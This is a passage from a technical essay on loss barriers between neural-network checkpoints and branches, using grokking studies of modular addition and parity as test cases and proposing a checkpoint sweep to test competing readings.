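The barrier of 4.93 is therefore a poor estimate of the barrier between two different mechanisms. Li and Shen's result is a more useful comparison, although they studied different models. Their best alignment method reduced the barrier between Pythia models with 160 million weights to 0.18, only slightly above the barrier between Speck and Shepard's twins. If alignment worked equally well on GPT-2, most of the apparent difference between the barrier for twins and the barrier for different seeds would disappear.

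The experiment also distinguishes what a model learned from how far it ended up from its twin. Fifty steps after the change, models that had seen a fluent passage predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other passage. By the end of training, this advantage was no longer detectable. But for the passage about the invented person, the distance from the twin grew from about 1.4 to 237, with most of the growth occurring by the midpoint of training.

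A row of random characters led to the same distance and a similar barrier, so neither measure depended on what the row contained. As with the single altered weight, training amplified a small difference whose content hardly mattered. But Speck and Shepard made the change only at step 200, so they would need to repeat the experiment at other steps to find when a run of this kind becomes stable.

### What connected branches have in common

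Yunis and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix in one finished branch with those of the same matrix in the other. They tested an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model.

In all four, they found the link described earlier between the absence of a barrier and shared top singular vectors, the strongest directions of each matrix. These vectors also stopped changing direction earlier in training than the weaker ones. This could explain why later branches are connected, since branches that split after the strongest directions have stabilised all share them.

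In a further experiment, the researchers removed the weaker half of the directions from every matrix except the last, and the networks performed almost as well as before. Removing the stronger half hurt performance far more.

To test whether the task alone determines the top singular vectors, Yunis and colleagues compared branches from different original runs. The branches split off at the same step and then trained on the same data in the same order, but there was a loss barrier between them and they did not share their top singular vectors. These vectors therefore depend on the particular run. The runs may still have used the same mechanism, because reordering a network's units changes its singular vectors but not what it computes.

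Connected branches can still differ in many ways. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that they share only a few top singular vectors, which helps explain how they can be far apart. It also reports that the endpoints of many branches spread out in as many independent directions as their number allowed, even with more than 300 branches of one small network. A run that has become stable is restricted to a region where averaging works, but the weights in that region can vary widely.

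### Whether a settled run has a fixed mechanism

Stability in this test does not show that a run's mechanism is fixed, because all the branches could undergo the same change of mechanism after they separate.

For example, when the two-feature model from the previous section is trained with a small penalty on large weights, two branches that start at (1, 0) and see the training examples in different orders both end near (½, ½), with no barrier between them. The run is stable from its first step, before its mechanism has changed.

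Conversely, the mechanism could be predictable long before the basin is, as the eight-layer linear networks suggest. A run may be unstable because small disturbances change how it divides a calculation among its layers, even though they hardly change the calculation itself.

Fort and colleagues' linear approximation gives only partial support for a link between stability and a fixed mechanism. In a model that is exactly linear in its weights, training can only change the strengths of a fixed set of features, so no new feature can form once the approximation holds. But the network's reliance on those features could still change completely, as in the two-feature model. The approximation may also miss small changes that matter for some inputs but hardly affect the training loss.

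The branches provide only indirect evidence of a change of mechanism. Shapira found that the predictions of connected copies continued to diverge as they trained apart, so stability did not settle every prediction. The copies could still rely on the same features while disagreeing on borderline images. CKA and singular vectors describe a network's internal organisation, but neither identifies a feature or traces a circuit.

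Juneja and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their text classifiers are in effect branches from one pre-trained model, and they used diagnostic data to test each classifier's strategy. The link between barriers and strategies was clear for BERT on MNLI but not for RoBERTa, so it may not generalize even between closely related models.

That experiment had only one branching point, at the end of pre-training. Branching the fine-tuning runs at many steps would show when the outcome becomes fixed. If copies branched at step 2,000 or later no longer end up in different clusters, and their scores on the word-overlap test no longer diverge, basin and strategy would have settled at the same point. If the scores settle much earlier or later than the clusters, stability would be a poor guide to the mechanism.

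A similar test could show whether stability changes at a transition. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, barriers between branches generally shrank as k increased. Kwok and colleagues found that stability improved fastest during the first 125 steps, well within the warm-up period, and more slowly after that. They were not following known transitions, so the curves could reflect a general trend towards stability. Lin and Wang branched grokking runs, which do contain a known transition, by changing a penalty on large weights, as the next section discusses.

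Suppose a run has a transition at step 20,000. An experimenter could branch it every 1,000 steps from 10,000 to 30,000, measure the barrier between each pair of finished copies and test every copy on diagnostic data. A sharp rise in stability at step 20,000 would suggest that chance decides the outcome during the transition. If the copies were already stable at step 10,000 and all still went through the transition, the run would have been bound to undergo the change, and the branching test would not detect it. Stability tends to rise during training anyway, so the experimenter would also need the same measurements from runs without a transition.

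## Grokking as a test case

Grokking avoids several of the problems with comparing checkpoints from before and after a transition. Both checkpoints fit the training data, so both have low training loss. Lubana and colleagues' conjecture requires this, and it also means that the choice of baseline matters little. Researchers can also use the whole training set at every step and keep the learning rate constant, as Lin and Wang do, which rules out random batches and learning-rate changes as causes of a barrier. For modular addition, researchers know which circuit the finished network uses, so they can compare a barrier with separate evidence about when the mechanism changed.

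### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, identified this circuit in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using weight decay, and tested it on the rest. The network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

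1. The embedding, which is the first set of weights, converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine the values for a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

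A single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is one too high scores 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves peak together only at the right answer.

Waves of this form explain 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the directions that carry the five frequencies inside the network raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

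### Circuit formation and the jump in accuracy

To find out when this circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues measured two further losses throughout training. The *restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the network would do with the Fourier circuit alone. The *excluded loss* removes those frequencies and covers only the training examples, so it shows how well the network could answer them without the circuit. The measurements divide training into three phases:

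| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises. The network increasingly uses the Fourier circuit for examples it had already memorised. Test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues conclude that this sudden drop comes at the end of a gradual change. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

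These phases affect which checkpoints to compare. Checkpoints from epochs 9,400 and 14,000 lie on either side of the jump in test performance, but both contain the Fourier circuit. A barrier between them might reflect the removal of memorised answers, but it would not show that the circuit formed during that period. The earlier checkpoint would have to come from around epoch 1,400 to span the circuit's formation.

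The long formation phase may not occur in all grokking. Lin and Wang adapted the two measures to *parity matching*, in which a network judges whether two numbers are both odd or both even. In the four runs they examined, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Until then, the last hidden layer also had almost no trace of the rule. Earlier layers might have contained parts of the circuit that the network was not yet using.

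### Whether a basin corresponds to an algorithm

Critics of a popular picture of grokking use Nanda and colleagues' results to argue that a visible basin in the loss landscape need not correspond to a single algorithm. In that picture, the network first enters a basin for memorisation, drifts along its floor and eventually enters a separate basin for the general rule. The critics point out that the network was building both algorithms at once, since its weights were also moving towards the rule while its falling loss mostly reflected better memorisation. They conclude that the visible shape of the landscape reflects whichever algorithm most influences the answers.

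One can picture the loss as the sum of two landscapes, one for each algorithm. The sum may look like the wider of the two basins, but a run can go downhill in both landscapes at the same time.

The argument slightly exaggerates how early the second algorithm appears. In it, the general circuit forms from roughly the start of training, but Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not use the key frequencies in the first 1,400 epochs. That delay is only a tenth of the 14,000 epochs the network took to finish the transition, so the main point still holds.

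One reply to the critics defines a basin more strictly, so that two networks share a basin only if they have the same intermediate steps as well as the same outputs. Under this definition, a network enters a new basin every time training adds or removes a piece of circuitry, and a grokking run may pass through dozens. This preserves the link between basins and algorithms only by definition, so measuring barriers could not test the link. Two checkpoints in different basins could have no barrier between them.

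Others objected that Lubana et al. and Juneja et al. had found similar mechanisms in models that share a basin and different mechanisms in models that do not. The critics answered that this pattern holds only for straight paths between models. Lubana et al. easily found curved low-loss paths between models with different mechanisms, and training does not have to follow a straight line.

The delay may also have an explanation that does not involve basins. A network can memorize answers one at a time, and each one immediately reduces the training loss. A rule for modular addition works only when all its parts are nearly right, so it takes longer to become useful, even if training improves both the rule and the memorized answers from early on. This fits the long formation phase that Nanda and colleagues observed.

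The critics make a good case that two circuits can grow together while the training loss stays low. But Nanda and colleagues did not measure the loss along the straight line from an early checkpoint to a late one, so their results don't show whether there is a barrier between the two checkpoints.

### When a grokking run settles

Lin and Wang measured barriers in grokking, but between different branches of a run. They used three tasks:

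- parity matching, with numbers from 0 to 47;
- *sparse parity*, in which the network sees 50 binary digits and has to report whether the sum of three particular digits is odd;
- addition modulo 67.

They branched the run every 25 epochs along the plateau, starting from the first checkpoint that fitted all the training data. In each branch they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it. They call this a *pulse*. They used ten pulse sizes, the largest of which changed the weight decay by 5 per cent in parity matching and 17 per cent in sparse parity. They made 239,260 branches in total from 70 baseline runs.

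Pulses of extra or reduced weight decay early in the plateau changed when the network generalised, but in no consistent order. Later in the plateau, extra weight decay made it generalise sooner, reduced weight decay made it generalise later, and larger pulses had larger effects. In one parity-matching run, this order appeared at around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. That run had fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about epoch 9,600.

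The barriers were calculated from the test loss on the line between each branch and its baseline, each taken when it first reached 95 per cent test accuracy. Later pulses left lower barriers, which fell towards zero for pulses applied well before generalisation was visible. In parity matching, the barriers dropped quickly at about the time the consistent order appeared. Pulses applied too late to produce a barrier still affected when the network generalised.

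Lin and Wang call this pattern *canalisation*, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who compared a developing cell to a ball rolling down a valley that becomes deeper and narrower. A late push can speed up or delay the ball's arrival but hardly changes where it ends up.

Late branches also have less time to move away from the baseline, which could explain the falling barriers. To check this, Lin and Wang compared pulses at the onset of the consistent order with pulses 500 epochs earlier in three parity-matching runs. They followed both sets of branches for several thousand epochs. The earlier pulses clearly changed the direction of training, while the later ones left it almost unchanged. This suggests that time is not the main explanation, although the comparison used a two-dimensional projection of the weight updates and did not measure barriers.

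Both endpoints of each line are generalising models, so the barriers show whether a pulse sent the run to a different generalising solution. They don't compare a network from before the transition with one from after it. They also suggest that a run can settle into a basin before its mechanism changes. In parity matching, pulses stopped producing large barriers thousands of epochs before the first measured sign of the rule. Stability in a branching test would therefore be a poor guide to when the rule appeared.

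The results differ between tasks. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the consistent order emerged, so the two changes do not have to coincide. However, the main experiments report only test-loss barriers, so there could still have been barriers in training loss at that stage. In the experiment described earlier, which used addition modulo 97, the test-loss barrier was near zero through most of the scan but the training-loss barrier collapsed late. That experiment replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights.

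The runs for two of the tasks are also unusual. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 parity-matching networks, but only 105 had a long plateau, a sharp rise and high final accuracy. They used the first 30. For sparse parity they used the 24 of 508 networks that met similar but stricter criteria. Modular addition needed no such selection. Branches that never reached 95 per cent test accuracy have no barrier value, and some parity-matching runs had many such branches. If the pulses that redirected a run most also tended to prevent it from generalising, the published barriers would understate the pulses' effect.

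### Crossing a barrier in a connected region

Tian and colleagues searched for curved paths between grokked models. They trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 from different starting weights, then connected each pair by moving one layer at a time. In ten repetitions, the loss on the path stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85 per cent. They conjectured from these results that all networks with a loss below this threshold form a single connected region.

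The losses cover the whole dataset, including the held-out examples, so every network on these paths can generalise. A network that has only memorised its training examples is outside the region. The only path shown for training data alone is for a different task, x to the power y modulo 97. The conjecture therefore does not establish that memorising and generalising networks belong to one region of low training loss.

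The course of a single run is more direct evidence that they do. In Tian and colleagues' main run, training accuracy reached 100 per cent at around epoch 1,000. The training loss then fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time held-out accuracy approached 99 per cent. The loss spiked occasionally but showed no sustained rise as the network went from memorising to generalising.

On this picture, a grokking run moves through the region of low training loss until it reaches the part that also has low held-out loss, so it is misleading to say that the run crosses a barrier. If there is a barrier on the straight line between an early and a late checkpoint, the region bends and the run has gone around the high loss. The picture also holds if there is no barrier, so Tian and colleagues' account predicts neither result.

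Their warning against confusing curved with linear connectivity matters here because the models in their pairs don't share early training or have aligned units. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* notes that the network halfway between two separately trained models often has a very high loss, so there may well be barriers on the straight line between the models in each pair.

Tian and colleagues also prevented grokking by changing only how they split the data into training and test sets, with the model, training settings and number of training examples unchanged. Because a + b = b + a, the answer to 3 + 5 is also the answer to 5 + 3. A random split often puts one of these mirrored examples in the training set and the other in the test set. When the researchers always kept both in the same set, the network did not generalise in any of ten runs. Full grokking returned when they reduced the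 share of mirrored pairs kept together from 70 to 60 per cent.

They attribute this to the share of distinct sums that appear in the training set in at least one order. A random half of the data covers 75 per cent of the sums, but a symmetric half covers only 50 per cent. Grokking returned when coverage rose from 65 to 68 per cent. When they varied the size of a random training set instead, full grokking appeared between 64 and 70 per cent coverage. The two ranges agree closely, which supports their explanation, at least for this task.

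Some other accounts of grokking use "barrier" for something other than a rise in loss. According to *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), *entropic barriers* can confine a run to part of a connected low-loss region. These barriers come from changes in curvature along a path whose loss stays low. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, when two branches split later, the loss on the line between them was lower, but entropic barriers were relatively more important.

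*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as "confinement, barrier growth, escape". The growing barrier is curvature perpendicular to the directions in which the run mostly moves. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) discusses another account, which needs no barrier. In that account, generalising solutions are more numerous and within reach, but the gradients become so weak after the network has fitted its training data that it moves towards them very slowly, like a glass settling into equilibrium. Measuring the loss on straight lines would not settle which of these accounts is right, because they are about curvature and speed.

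### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a sweep of training-loss barriers between checkpoints from before and after the transition in a single grokking run. Such a sweep could follow the design of Frankle's measurements on image classifiers, which compare many checkpoints with the final network.

The nearest equivalent is in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). They trained transformers on two arithmetic tasks, one of them addition modulo 97. At each epoch, they plotted the loss in the direction of the network's weights just after it grokked. They report two minima of the training loss, only one of which has low validation loss. They conclude that the network groks when it escapes from the other minimum.

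The line that Notsawo and colleagues plotted generally misses the later checkpoint, because they rescaled each unit's part of the direction separately to match the size of that unit's current weights. The training loss must rise between two minima on this line, but that rise may not be a barrier between the checkpoints. The researchers give no barrier heights, and they warn that such plots need careful interpretation because they reduce a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions to one.

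For a proper sweep, an experimenter would save checkpoints from the moment the network fits its training data to the end of the run, then measure the training-loss barrier between each one and the final network. The competing readings of grokking suggest different results:

| Reading | Barrier between an earlier checkpoint and the final network |
|---|---|
| The jump is a move from one basin to another | High throughout the plateau, then drops at the jump |
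| A new circuit grows beside the old one | Falls as the circuit forms and is low before the jump |
| The run drifts within a basin on which it settled earlier | Low from about the time when pulses stop producing barriers |
| Barriers reflect only the distance or route between checkpoints | Falls smoothly, and does the same in runs that never grok |

The second prediction depends on how the two circuits share the weights, which a toy calculation can illustrate. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, information passes through six weight matrices on its way from the input numbers to the output scores. Suppose that memorisation and the Fourier circuit use separate paths through these matrices, and that each path gives a margin of 10 at full strength. The final network has only the Fourier path. The earlier checkpoint has the full memorising path, along with a Fourier path whose weights have reached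 a fraction f of their final size. At position s on the line between them, the margin is

m = 10(1 − s)⁶ + 10[f + s(1 − f)]⁶

If all 112 wrong answers have the same score, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−m)). The highest loss on the line then depends on how far the Fourier path has grown:

| Size of the Fourier weights at the earlier checkpoint (f) | Highest loss on the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.42 |
| 0.5 | 3.12 |
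| 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.005 |

In the toy calculation, the barrier has gone by the time the Fourier path is complete, before cleanup has begun to weaken the memorising path. The two circuits probably overlap in a real network. In Nanda and colleagues' fully trained transformer, 433 of the 512 units in one layer each responded mainly to a single key frequency, so many units that had helped to store answers probably took on new roles. This could keep the barrier high for longer than in the toy calculation.

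No single task would distinguish all the readings. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition task, the circuit forms well before the jump, so the first two readings predict that the barrier disappears at different times. In parity matching, the first measured sign of the rule comes just before the jump, so the same two readings are hard to tell apart. But pulses stop producing barriers in that task thousands of epochs earlier. If the barrier to the final network also disappeared at that point, its disappearance would mark when the run settled rather than when the rule appeared.

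Tian and colleagues' symmetric division of the data would be a useful control, because it gives runs of the same length with the same settings but no transition. If equally distant checkpoints in those runs had barriers just as high, the transition would not be the cause of the barrier in the grokking runs. Training loss spikes with both divisions, so the experimenter would have to choose checkpoints away from the spikes.

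The comparison also requires alignment. In Lin and Wang's parity-matching networks, reordering the units or reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so the search for an alignment would have to cover both symmetries. Nanda and colleagues have published model checkpoints, and Lin and Wang offer theirs on request, so the sweep might need no new training. Any new training could use Tian and colleagues' setup, in which a run takes about 25 minutes on a single graphics processor.

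A barrier that remained after alignment would not clearly support inferring a change of mechanism from a barrier. As explained earlier, the memorising network and the final one count as similar if the only features considered are the two input numbers. In that case, a barrier that no symmetry could remove would contradict Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, even if it appeared exactly when the circuit changed. If there were no barrier at any stage, the test would have missed one of the best-documented changes of circuit in a neural network.
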